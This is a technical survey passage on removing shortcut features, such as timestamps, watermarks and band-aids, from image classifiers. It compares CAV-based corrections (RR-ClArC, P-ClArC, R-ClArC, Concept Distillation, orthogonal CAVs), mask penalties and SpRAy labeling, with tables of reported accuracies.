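Dreyer and colleagues ran RR-ClArC on VGG-16 with five types of CAV. The pattern-CAV gave clearly higher biased accuracy than the four classifier-CAVs for all three inserted artifacts, which is consistent with its better alignment. Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison with timestamps on skin images, brightened X-rays and real band-aids. In VGG-16, the share of attribution on the timestamp fell from 62% before correction to between 54% and 60% with the classifier-CAVs and to 26% with the pattern-CAV. The table shows biased accuracy for the other two networks.

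| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | Classifier-CAVs | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54% | 54–60% | 73% |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48% | 67–74% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 54–55% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 47–50% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 82% | 82% | 79% |

The pattern-CAV was better in three of these five cases. For brightness in ResNet-18, three of the four classifier-CAVs did better than the pattern-CAV and the fourth did equally well. Pahde and colleagues suspect that this is because other useful signals are correlated with the artifact's direction. The real band-aids had little effect on either of these networks before correction, so there was not much to correct. The pattern-CAV also lowered clean accuracy, from 84% to 76% for the timestamp in ResNet-18 and from 79% to 74% for brightness in EfficientNet-B0.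 Some of the classifier-CAVs left both accuracies almost unchanged, possibly because a penalty along a direction that the head barely uses has little effect.

In Dreyer and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, accuracy on biased data rose with λ to a peak and then fell. Attribution to the artifact was lowest near that peak. With stronger penalties, the attribution maps for the X-rays and skin images no longer made sense. Dreyer and colleagues expect a strong penalty to suppress valid features too when the CAV is slightly inaccurate or the artifact's direction overlaps with useful directions.

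Weak penalties needed more passes to take effect than strong ones, which had converged after a single pass. With very strong penalties, accuracy kept falling as training continued, possibly in part because of numerical instability. In the linear example, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies *u* by 1 − 2ηλ, so *u* grows instead of shrinking once ηλ exceeds 1.

Other details of the loss mattered less. Random signs in **m** worked slightly better than setting all entries to 1, and replacing the square with the absolute value or the cosine made no clear difference. Using the sum of the log-probabilities, as RRR does, was less reliable than using the class scores: it worked well for the X-rays but failed to remove the timestamp shortcut on ImageNet. It also can't be used to correct a single class. Delzer and Bender therefore tuned the form of the loss along with the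 other settings.

### Concept Distillation

Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, also fine-tune a network against its sensitivity to a CAV, but they penalize an angle instead of a slope. Their concept loss is

|cos(∇*L*, **h**)|,

where ∇*L* is the gradient of a training loss with respect to the activations. Because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, the scale of the activations doesn't matter, and a weight of about 20 worked best in their experiments. The drawback is that a head can reduce the angle without reducing the slope. If **h** is (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and one of (3, 40) has a cosine of 0.07, but both have a slope of 3 along **h**.

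The CAV comes from a second network, the teacher, because a biased network can fail to separate a concept from the class it appears with. If every zero in the training data is red, the network's own direction for "red" may partly encode "zero". Gupta and colleagues use DINO, a large network pretrained on many images without labels, and train a small autoencoder to translate its activations into those of the network they are correcting. The CAV needs only 50 to 150 example images, such as colored patches and random white shapes. These don't have to come from the training data, so the method works even if every training image of a class has the artifact, whereas RR-ClArC needs images of that class without the artifact.

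They also replace the usual training loss inside the cosine with the average squared distance from an image's activations to the centers of seven clusters, computed separately for each class. If one computes this distance in the CAV's layer, its gradient is twice the vector from the average center to the image's activations. The loss then discourages images of the same class from differing along the concept's direction, but it doesn't directly limit how the head uses that direction. A color that all zeros share would be part of the centers and escape the penalty, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the clusters help as much as they do.

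Gupta and colleagues tested the method on three sets of handwritten digits and one of faces. In the digit sets, a color, a gray patch or a texture reveals the digit during training but misleads the network in the test images. In the face set, the task is to recognize gender, and the network trains on young women and old men but is tested on old women and young men. The table shows test accuracy.

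| Shortcut | Uncorrected | RRR | Concept loss, own CAV | Concept loss, teacher's CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the digit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 27.0% | 41.8% |
| Gray patch | 52.8% | 99.0% | 87.5% | 98.6% |
| Texture of the digit | 11.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% | 48.8% |
| Age | 56.9% | not tested | 59.4% | 63.0% |

RRR was enough for the gray patch, which has a clear outline, but it failed for color and texture, which cover the digit itself. Adding an RRR term to the concept loss raised accuracy to 50.9% for color and 56.6% for texture. Both figures are much higher than for the uncorrected networks but still low for handwritten digits. For age, the gain over the best competing method, which reached 61.3%, was within the reported uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues did not compare their method with RR-ClArC.

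The teacher must have learned the concept. With a teacher trained only on gray digits, accuracy on the colored digits was 23.6%, lower than without a teacher. Accuracy was about as low, at 23.2%, with a teacher that had the same color bias in 90% of its training images.

Gupta and colleagues don't mention freezing the layers below the CAV, and one of their tests suggests that the concept's direction moves during training. After 199 steps the concept loss had fallen from 105.98 to 9.51, but it rose to 20.61 when they recomputed the CAV. They kept the original CAV because recomputing it regularly changed accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

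They also report that the TCAV score for color fell from 0.52 to 0.21, and they count this as a success. If the target were 0.5, the uncorrected network would look almost insensitive to color, even though it classified only 0.1% of the test digits correctly once the colors changed. The corrected network did far better on those digits but would look more biased.

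## Removing a shortcut without damaging what the task needs

A correction is *selective* if it removes the artifact's influence on the predictions and leaves valid features alone. A network that ignores both the timestamp and the fish would pass every test of timestamp reliance, so one also has to check what else the correction changed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, suggest checking this by running the method on a classifier that never used the artifact. A selective method should leave that classifier unchanged.

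They also propose a *spuriousness score*, |1 − *A*/*A*\*|, where *A* is the classifier's accuracy on the minority groups and *A*\* is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the artifact on the same groups. If *A* is 60% and *A*\* is 80%, the score is 0.25.

A correction can harm the model if another class depends on the removed feature, or if the artifact's direction overlaps with a valid concept's. Even a correction that affects only the artifact can lower accuracy on some images if the artifact had been hiding the effect of a second shortcut.

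### When another class needs the feature

A timestamp is irrelevant to identifying a tench, but rows of glowing digits are good evidence of a digital clock. Dreyer and colleagues added the timestamp to ImageNet photographs and picked the 20 classes whose scores rose the most in each pretrained network. After correcting the tench shortcut, they measured accuracy on clean images of these classes.

In VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC clearly lowered accuracy on the related classes. Both change activations that all 1,000 class scores share, so neither can be limited to tench. RRR and RR-ClArC penalized only the gradient of the tench score, and accuracy on the related classes held up. When Dreyer and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to all classes, accuracy fell about as much as with A-ClArC and P-ClArC. The protection therefore came from limiting the penalty to the tench score.

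ResNet-18 was an exception, because P-ClArC raised its accuracy on the related classes. Dreyer and colleagues think that the projection added some "timestamp" to images that had less of it than average, which helped the network recognize classes such as clocks. Although this side effect was helpful, the correction still changed how the network classifies clocks.

Limiting the correction to one class requires knowing which classes' scores depend on the shortcut. Even after a correction stops timestamps from affecting the tench score, a timestamp on a photograph of a trout can still raise the clock score. Correcting one class also helps little when there are only two, such as benign and malignant, since both scores depend on the same shortcut.

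### How removal can destroy the task's own features

P-ClArC assumes that clean images don't vary along the artifact's CAV. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption and found that they vary considerably. One artifact was a bright reflection on skin photographs. In ResNet-18, clean images with pale skin or white patches also scored high along the reflection's CAV, and a doctor might want the network to detect white patches. In an EfficientNet-B0 trained on computer-generated birds, the cosines between ten artifact CAVs and the average directions of the ten classes ranged from −0.80 to 0.90.

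Some of this overlap can come from the samples used to compute the direction. Kumar and colleagues prove that a *probe*, a classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations, can pick up features of the main task even if the concept's own features separate the samples perfectly. The proof assumes a classifier that makes the gap between samples with and without the concept as wide as possible, as an SVM does. In an invented example of this problem, the first activation is positive for tench, and the second is positive for images with a timestamp.

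| Image | Activations | After projecting out (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tench, timestamp | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Other fish, no timestamp | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Other fish, timestamp | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Tench, no timestamp | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second activation alone identifies every timestamp, with the closest images at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Weighting both activations equally increases that distance to 1.41, so an SVM, which maximizes it, learns equal weights. Half the weight in the resulting CAV is therefore on the fish activation.

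Suppose that before the projection, the head read only the first activation, so it classified every fish correctly and ignored timestamps. After the projection, its input is half the difference between the two original activations. The head now depends on the timestamp and can't distinguish the two most common groups. The projected points all lie on one line, so a second round of probing and projecting sets every point to (0, 0).

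Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They applied iterative nullspace projection, the repeated method described earlier, to classifiers trained not to use the concept being removed. One classifier had to find number words in a sentence, and the concept to remove was the sentence's length. Its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the same as guessing, no matter how strongly length correlated with the label. A classifier that detects contradictions lost all its accuracy when the concept to remove was negation words, unless negation and contradiction were uncorrelated.

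Stopping early didn't prevent the damage. In the sentence-length test with an 80% match between concept and label, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25% at the point where accuracy began to drop. By then, the method had made the classifier more dependent on length than it was at the start.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every removal method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. The pattern-CAV isn't a probe, but its direction also includes the fish feature unless all the samples come from one class. Computed from the two tench images in the table, it is (0, 4), which is the timestamp's direction. A probe trained only on tench images would also find this direction, and Kumar and colleagues train the clean probes they use for comparison this way.

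So computing CAVs within one class addresses much of the critique. It doesn't help when valid features correlate with the artifact inside that class, or when the network actually represents the artifact and a valid concept in overlapping directions.

### Correcting only some images

Bareeva and colleagues accept that the directions overlap and limit how often the projection runs. Their method, Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), works in three steps:

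1. The network classifies the image as usual.
2. A condition determines which artifacts, if any, to remove from this image.
3. If there are none, the prediction stands. Otherwise the method projects out the chosen CAVs, and the head computes a new prediction.

The condition can be that the network predicted a class known to be tied to the artifact, or that a detector found the artifact in the image. Bareeva and colleagues also suggest checking whether the artifact mattered for the prediction or whether the image belongs to a cluster with a known bad strategy, or asking an expert. They tested the predicted class, the detector, and the two together.

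To remove several artifacts at once, they use

**a**′ = **a** − **V**(**V**ᵀ**V**)⁻¹**V**ᵀ(**a** − **z**),

where the columns of **V** are the CAVs and **z** is the mean activation of images with none of these artifacts. The inverse in the middle accounts for overlap between the CAVs, so two similar CAVs don't remove their common part twice.

R-ClArC needs no fine-tuning, only a second run of the head for some images. The detector is an SVM on the same activations and correctly classified 88.6% to 100% of held-out samples, depending on the artifact and network. For the projection, Bareeva and colleagues used pattern-CAVs computed from pairs of images with and without a pasted artifact. For band-aids in EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-CAV from naturally occurring examples had an average cosine of −0.08 with the change that a pasted band-aid caused, compared with 0.45 for the CAV from pasted pairs.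 The comparison favors the pasted pairs because they resemble the test, but a CAV with a cosine near zero is a poor basis for any correction.

Their simplest experiment has two classes of generated birds, A and B. They placed a green box next to a third of the A birds in the training data and relabeled those images as B. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on birds without the box, then on birds with it.

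| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, if the answer is B | R-ClArC, if it detects a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.8% / 12.1% | 40.1% / 100% | 40.1% / 100% | 97.6% / 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 98.8% / 27.3% | 59.9% / 0% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 95.2% / 3.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4% / 6.1% | 91.6% / 3.0% | 99.4% / 6.1% | 99.4% / 3.0% |

The other results for ResNet-18 with a box detector suggest that P-ClArC's apparent success there comes from the network always answering A. The test set has 100 birds of each class, and the percentages fit a split of the A birds into 67 without a box and 33 with one. A network that always answers A would then score 67 out of 167, or 40.1%, on clean birds and 100% on birds with a box, which are exactly P-ClArC's figures. In VGG-16, P-ClArC's figures match a network that always answers B.

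The projection had apparently destroyed ResNet-18's ability to tell the birds apart, but R-ClArC applied it only where "A" happened to be the right answer. A class B bird with a green box would probably get the wrong label, but the test seems to have contained none. For the other two networks, R-ClArC preserved most or all of the clean accuracy but did not improve the answers for birds with a box.

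In a second experiment with ten bird classes, up to ten different objects appeared in the background of half the birds of one class. In ResNet-18, projecting out all ten CAVs for every image reduced clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, while R-ClArC with both conditions kept it at 93.3%. In EfficientNet-B0, clean accuracy with R-ClArC was 83.4%, close to the original 86.6%, but accuracy on birds with the planted objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5%. The original 97.0% may have depended on the objects, but 1.5% is well below the 10% expected from guessing.

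The ISIC2019 skin photographs contain three natural artifacts: band-aids, skin markings and reflections. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, then on test images with a reflection pasted onto each.

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, predicted class | R-ClArC, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% / 50.1% | 61.0% / 45.1% | 83.3% / 59.5% | 83.0% / 50.3% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% / 20.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 79.2% / 27.4% |
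| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% / 57.9% | 51.5% / 51.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

Using the predicted class as the condition improved accuracy on the pasted reflections by 8 to 28 percentage points across the three networks. Also requiring a detection preserved more of EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images, but lost much of the gain on reflections in the other two networks. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such losses to conditions that fail to trigger when they should.

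R-ClArC largely passes Kumar and colleagues' check on images that don't trigger its condition, because it doesn't act on them. On images that do, the projection is as damaging as before, and Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that it can still alter valid concepts.

### Making correlated CAVs orthogonal

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to fix the directions themselves. They compute the CAVs of many concepts together and penalize any pair that isn't perpendicular:

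*L* = *L*_CAV + α ‖**CC**ᵀ − **I**‖².

*L*_CAV is the loss that defines the pattern-CAV, summed over the concepts. Each row of **C** is a CAV, so **CC**ᵀ contains the cosine between every pair, and **I** is the identity matrix. The squared double bars mean the sum of all squared entries. Two CAVs with a cosine of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6², or 0.72. For the pairs that matter most, one can multiply the cosine by β before squaring. With β = 100, the same pair adds 7,200.

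Whether this improves the CAVs depends on why they overlap. Suppose a white box appears in 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, and the network represents the two in perpendicular directions of equal strength. The timestamp's CAV then contains 0.4 times the box's direction, so it points 22 degrees away from the timestamp's true direction. If half of all images have a timestamp, the two CAVs are only 43 degrees apart. Rotating both outward by the same amount until they are perpendicular brings each to within 2 degrees of its true direction.

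But the network might represent the timestamp and the box in directions 43 degrees apart. Both CAVs could then be correct before the rotation, which would move each one 24 degrees away from its correct direction. The cosines are the same in both cases.

Erogullari and colleagues tested the loss on the 40 labeled attributes of the CelebA portraits, such as neckties and mustaches, which often occur together. To check that the CAVs still represented their concepts, they measured the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher along the CAV than a random image without it. In VGG-16, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 made the CAVs perpendicular and slightly raised the average AUROC, but much larger values sharply lowered it. The effect varied by concept, with "pale skin" becoming easier to detect and "young" becoming harder.

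A CAV can detect a concept well while pointing in the wrong direction, so a removal test is more informative than a detection test. Erogullari and colleagues trained VGG-16 to recognize blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others. They also added white boxes in the proportions used above. P-ClArC with the ordinary pattern-CAV slightly improved accuracy on images with a timestamp but clearly lowered it on clean images. With the orthogonal CAV (α = 1, β = 100), accuracy was good on both. The heatmap for the orthogonal CAV also focused on the timestamp, whereas the heatmap for the ordinary CAV included the box.

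This comes closer to answering Kumar and colleagues than R-ClArC does. Blond hair is one of the 40 attributes, so the loss pushes the timestamp's CAV away from the feature the task needs. However, the result comes from one network and one planted artifact, and a CAV computed from blond portraits alone might have given part of the same benefit. The method also needs labels for every concept one wants to protect.

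### When a second shortcut takes over

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that methods designed to reduce one shortcut often increase reliance on another. In their UrbanCars dataset, a network has to tell city cars from country cars. Each car appears against a city or country background, next to a city or country object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background matches the car in 95% of the training images, and so does the object. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

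Worst-group accuracy (WGA) mostly reflects images in which both the background and the object mislead, so it can miss when a method reduces reliance on one shortcut but increases reliance on the other. Li and colleagues instead report the drop in accuracy, or gap, when only the background misleads, when only the object does, and when both do. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports that giving more weight to images misclassified by a first network closed the background gap on UrbanCars but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

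In natural photographs, training a network to rely less on texture may make it rely more on a watermark, depending on how reliance is measured. Li and colleagues added a watermark like the Chinese characters on ImageNet's carton pictures to all test images. The overall accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, which should reduce its reliance on texture. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points, which suggests that it relied on the watermark more than the ordinary network did, but its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, which suggests that it relied on the watermark less.

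*Peel, Don't Whack* derives a rule for when such a trade happens. Each feature adds its strength to a total if it favors the right class and subtracts it if it favors the wrong one. The network classifies a group correctly if this total, called the margin, is above zero. Suppose the bird in a photograph has a strength of 1, the background 1.5 and a watermark 1.2. The table gives the margin for each group.

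| What misleads | Nothing removed | Background removed | Watermark removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Background | 0.7 | 2.2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Watermark | 1.3 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the group where only the watermark misleads, the original margin is 1 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3. Removing the background lowers it to −0.2, so the network now gets this group wrong. The watermark still contributes −1.2, but the background's 1.5 no longer offsets it. Even so, the worst margin over all groups improves from −1.7 to −0.2.

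In this model, removing another shortcut never lowers WGA, but it may not raise it. In this example, WGA stays at zero until both shortcuts are gone. Removing only some of the shortcuts is enough if the valid feature is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. If the watermark's strength had been 0.8, removing only the background would have been enough.

The rule holds exactly for a linear classifier without a bias term, trained on balanced classes in which the features vary independently within each class. In one version, which assumes unlimited data, a feature's strength is the logarithm of its odds of matching the label. A shortcut that matches the label in 95% of the images has a strength of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. In the other version, the valid feature and the remaining shortcuts always match the label in the training data, and a feature's strength is the square of its size.

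Removal here means training on images that have all been edited to randomize the shortcut. When only half the images were edited, 35% of the predicted losses occurred in simulations. The arithmetic also applies to P-ClArC if the head is linear and the CAV is exact, because the projection then cancels one vote and leaves the others unchanged. Fine-tuning the head can also change the remaining votes.

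The rule mostly held for deep networks. In the test with four shortcuts planted in cat and dog images, 72.5% of the 512 possible changes in group accuracy were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those went in the predicted direction. When a correction removed a helpful shortcut but left a misleading one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

Further corrections were predicted not to affect groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been removed, but those groups lost 8.5 points. The network could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone, so it had been right on some images only because of a shortcut.

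The effect was smaller for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and used to classify bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Retraining only the last layer reached 95.7% on the birds but 19.0% on the cats and dogs, where the network had been trained from scratch and never learned to represent the animals well.

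Each shortcut is also harder to detect when a model has learned several. With eight planted in the cat and dog images, randomizing any single one rarely changed a prediction, because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring the change in the score found all eight. Pasting in an artifact and comparing only the final predictions can therefore miss a shortcut that becomes decisive once the others are gone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the related point that tests for known shortcuts don't establish that a model has switched to valid features.

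*Peel, Don't Whack* proposes PEEL, a procedure that removes shortcuts one after another. It edits images, measures how much each type of edit changes the score, has a person or a second model inspect a sample of the edits, and retrains the network on those that pass. In one variant, a language model suggests candidate shortcuts by comparing images the network gets wrong with those it classifies confidently. The table shows this variant's WGA with exact edits from a library made for each benchmark and with edits from an image generator.

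| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background and watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |

The library already contains the right edits, so the middle column's results are closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect. On CelebA, which has no such library, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% from ordinary training. The generator rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed the kind of background.

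Edits that damage the object are more harmful than edits that change nothing. In the bird photographs with only the background removed, letting through 5% of edits that swapped the bird but kept its label reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

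## Finding the artifact and labeling examples of it

Someone has to notice a shortcut before it can be corrected. PEEL uses a language model to suggest possible shortcuts based on the network's mistakes, but the mask penalties and the ClArC methods start with an artifact that a person has already identified. That person then has to mark it in real images, and how much work this takes depends on the method.

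Mask penalties need outlines, while a CAV needs only yes-or-no artifact labels for a sample of images. Delzer and Bender point out that Group DRO needs these labels for every training and validation image, but retraining the last layer needs them for a small balanced set.

Delzer and Bender also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no artifact labels. An image generator alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and a person judges whether the image now really shows the other class. If, for example, the face still isn't smiling and only the watermark has become bolder, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The person doesn't have to know about the watermark in advance but must judge many images. Delzer and Bender generated four altered versions of each image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000, and used a second network,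 trained on balanced data, instead of a person to judge them.

At an assumed five seconds per yes-or-no label, labeling 1,000 images takes less than an hour and a half, but labeling all 1.3 million images in ImageNet takes about 1,800 hours. A CAV needs only a sample, but even a sample is laborious to collect if one kind of image is rare. In the fish table from the first section, 2% of the tench images have no timestamp, so a person has to look through about 50 to find one.

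### How SpRAy groups images

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, can take over part of this work. It assumes that attribution maps look alike when the network decides in the same way. For the images of one class, the procedure that Delzer and Bender describe has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map **r**ᵢ for every image *i*.
2. Link each image to the images with the most similar maps. The weight of a link is exp(−‖**r**ᵢ − **r**ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as the maps differ more. Pairs without a link get a weight of 0.
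3. Compute **L** = **I** − **D**⁻¹**S**, where **S** contains all the weights and **D** contains each image's total weight. Then take the *k* eigenvectors of **L** with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one number per image, so together they give every image *k* coordinates, called its spectral embedding.
4. Group the images by these coordinates, either with a clustering algorithm or by eye on a two-dimensional plot. A person then looks at each cluster and decides whether its images share an artifact.

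The third step places linked images close together. In an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, each image's number is the weighted average of its linked images' numbers. Suppose there are four images, with the first linked to the second and the third linked to the fourth. The vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both meet this condition, so the first two images get the coordinates (1, 0) and the last two get (0, 1). In real data, some links connect images from different groups, so the points in each group are more spread out.

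Delzer and Bender illustrate the procedure with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros are red and all other digits are white. The zeros form two clearly separate clusters, one that the network recognizes by color and one by shape.

SpRAy can also cluster attributions to neurons in an inner layer rather than to pixels, which lets it label unlocalized artifacts too, at least in principle. A color cast, for example, covers the same pixels as the object, so the heatmaps for two different strategies can look alike, but the strategies may use different neurons.

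### How accurate the labels are

Delzer and Bender compared SpRAy's labels with the true ones. Most of their datasets came in two versions of 1,000 images each. One version has two rare groups, like the fish table, and the other has only one. In the version with one rare group, half of the first class has the artifact (25% of all images with it, 25% without), but almost none of the second class does (1% with it, 49% without). Each cell of the table shows how many of the images labeled "no artifact" really have none, then how many of those labeled "artifact" really have it. For continuous features such as brightness, the choice of which side to call the artifact is arbitrary.

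| Shortcut | Rare groups | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | two | 100% / 100% | 81.8% / 99.8% |
| Background brightness | one | 99.2% / 98.4% | 99.8% / 100% |
| Watermark opacity | two | 99.1% / 20.0% | 58.3% / 99.4% |
| Watermark opacity | one | no usable labels | no usable labels |
| Hospital's color cast | two | no usable labels | 72.7% / 99.6% |
| Hospital's color cast | one | 71.3% / 64.5% | 99.8% / 81.8% |
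| Gender | two or one | no usable labels | no usable labels |

The experiments also used a natural dataset of ovarian follicles, in which follicle size is the shortcut. Accuracy on this dataset ranged from 63.4% to 96.5%.

The 20% for watermark opacity means that only 6 of the 30 portraits labeled as having a bold watermark had one. Four more were among the 470 portraits labeled as having a faint one. The 24 wrong images were in the cluster because their attribution maps resembled those of the others, so whatever else they have in common becomes part of the CAV. Random errors would only shorten the pattern-CAV to about a fifth of its length, though chance differences between images would then matter about five times as much.

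Computing this CAV from the second class, where 7 of the 12 images labeled "faint" are correct, would be safer. One could also remove the wrong images from a small cluster by hand. This is quick for 30 portraits if the artifact is clearly present or absent, but harder for a watermark of medium opacity.

Delzer and Bender had expected better results for the watermark, since the original SpRAy paper used one as its example. They suggest that the continuous opacity made the task harder, and that ten images were too few to form a recognizable cluster. Labeling can also go wrong when neither group is rare, as it did with the color cast. In the version with one rare group, the first class had 250 images from each hospital, yet only about two thirds of its labels were correct, when guessing would get half right. Delzer and Bender note that the color cast is often subtle.

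SpRAy can also find a pattern other than the one the user is looking for. A few tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across part of them, and in the version with two rare groups, all of these happened to be in the same class. SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of by color cast. In the portraits sorted by hair color, it often grouped images by background color instead of gender. These may be real shortcuts that the experimenters hadn't planned, but without labels for them, nobody could measure whether correcting them helped.

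### Clustering by eye

The accuracies in the table come from clusters that people outlined by hand on a plot. Delzer and Bender also tried four clustering algorithms, but only DBSCAN produced clusters good enough for correcting a network, and only occasionally. They suspect the algorithms did poorly because one group is 49 times as large as the other.

Delzer and Bender used two common techniques, t-SNE and UMAP, to flatten the coordinates into a plot. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but tended to break the large group into several pieces, which can mislead someone who is picking out groups by eye and doesn't know how many strategies to expect. Clear heatmaps did not guarantee good clusters. The portraits had readable heatmaps but poor clusters, while rough-looking heatmaps for the squares with bright and dark backgrounds often gave very good ones. Good clusters seem to depend on heatmaps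 being consistent within a group and different between groups.

For some datasets, acceptable clusters appeared only after extensive tuning of the layer, the number of eigenvectors and other settings. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could repeat this. Someone who knows that the watermarks vary can try settings until the plot separates faint ones from bold ones, but there is no comparable way to recognize a good setting without that knowledge. Still, Delzer and Bender know of no other broadly applicable method except labeling by hand. Their corrections usually worked less well with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

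### From labels to masks

Even with good labels, a mask penalty needs outlines of the artifact. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) generates them automatically, as part of a cycle that finds an artifact, locates it in the images, corrects the network and tests the network again.

SpRAy and concept relevance propagation (CRP) are two methods for finding artifacts. CRP passes an attribution back through a single channel of the network, which shows what that channel contributes to the decision. A person then looks at the image regions where each channel mattered most. If the regions for one channel all show band-aids, the person has found both an artifact and some examples of it. The number of channels is fixed, so this inspection doesn't take longer for a larger dataset.

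The examples are enough to train a classifier-CAV, **h**. Pahde and colleagues then compute the attribution map for **h** · **a**(*x*), the same heatmap that can be used to check a CAV by eye, and turn it into a mask that marks each pixel as artifact or not. A classifier-CAV is reasonable here because making the mask only requires detecting the artifact.

They used the masks with RRR but replaced the squared gradient with

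(|∇*f*| · **m**) / (‖∇*f*‖ ‖**m**‖),

where *f* is the score of the predicted class, |∇*f*| contains the sizes of its pixel gradients and **m** is the mask. This is the cosine between the gradient sizes and the mask. Shrinking all gradients by the same factor doesn't change it, so a network can't reduce this penalty merely by becoming less responsive everywhere, as it can with the original RRR.

Pahde and colleagues ran their experiments on images of skin lesions from ISIC 2019 and X-rays of children's hands from the Pediatric Bone Age dataset. They fine-tuned only the last dense layers, for ten epochs. To test the correction for band-aids, they used masks to cut band-aids out of some skin images and pasted them onto others. The table compares RRR with the same fine-tuning without a penalty.

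| Network | Attribution on band-aids | Accuracy with pasted band-aids | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.5% → 14.3% | 71.5% → 74.4% | 80.1% → 78.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.1% → 30.3% | 76.8% → 77.1% | 83.3% → 83.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 45.6% → 34.5% | 80.1% → 80.1% | 85.4% → 84.6% |

The gains for real band-aids are small. Part of the remaining loss of accuracy probably comes from pasted band-aids covering the lesion, which no correction can repair. The masks worked better for a line of text that the experimenters inserted into images of one class. With the text in every test image, RRR raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 35.6% to 75.7% and EfficientNet-B0's from 30.2% to 65.9%. VGG-16 reached only 32.4%, up from 19.1%. Pahde and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning the last layer isn't enough when the artifact's signal is this strong.

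The same masks determine what the penalty covers, where the test measures attribution, and which pixels get pasted into the test images. If the masks leave out the edge of the band-aids, the penalty, the measurement and the test images all leave it out too, and the correction looks better than it is. Attribution can also make a correction look worse than it is. A-ClArC raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with the inserted text to 79.4%, more than RRR did, although the attribution on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%.

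Pahde and colleagues also corrected VGG-16 for skin markers, band-aids and rulers in turn. They kept the earlier penalties active in each round so that the network wouldn't relearn an artifact. After three rounds, attribution had fallen from 18.4% to 14.6% for skin markers, from 45.5% to 15.7% for band-aids and from 24.2% to 8.5% for rulers. Accuracy with these artifacts pasted in rose by 0.6, 3.0 and 3.1 percentage points, while accuracy on the original images barely changed. Pahde and colleagues found no new shortcuts but warn that retraining larger parts of the network might introduce some.

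This largely removes the objection that masks take too much work to make, as long as the artifact has an outline. A mask penalty then starts from the same yes-or-no labels as a CAV correction, and a person only has to check some of the masks. Several networks can share the same masks. But wrong labels lead to a wrong CAV and then to wrong masks, so masks made this way depend on the step that worked least reliably for Delzer and Bender.

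This procedure doesn't help with unlocalized artifacts, because even an accurate mask covers the whole image. The cosine penalty is then highest when all pixels matter equally, so fine-tuning would push the network to rely on a few pixels, regardless of what those pixels show. Pahde and colleagues leave such artifacts to future research.

### Describing the artifact in words

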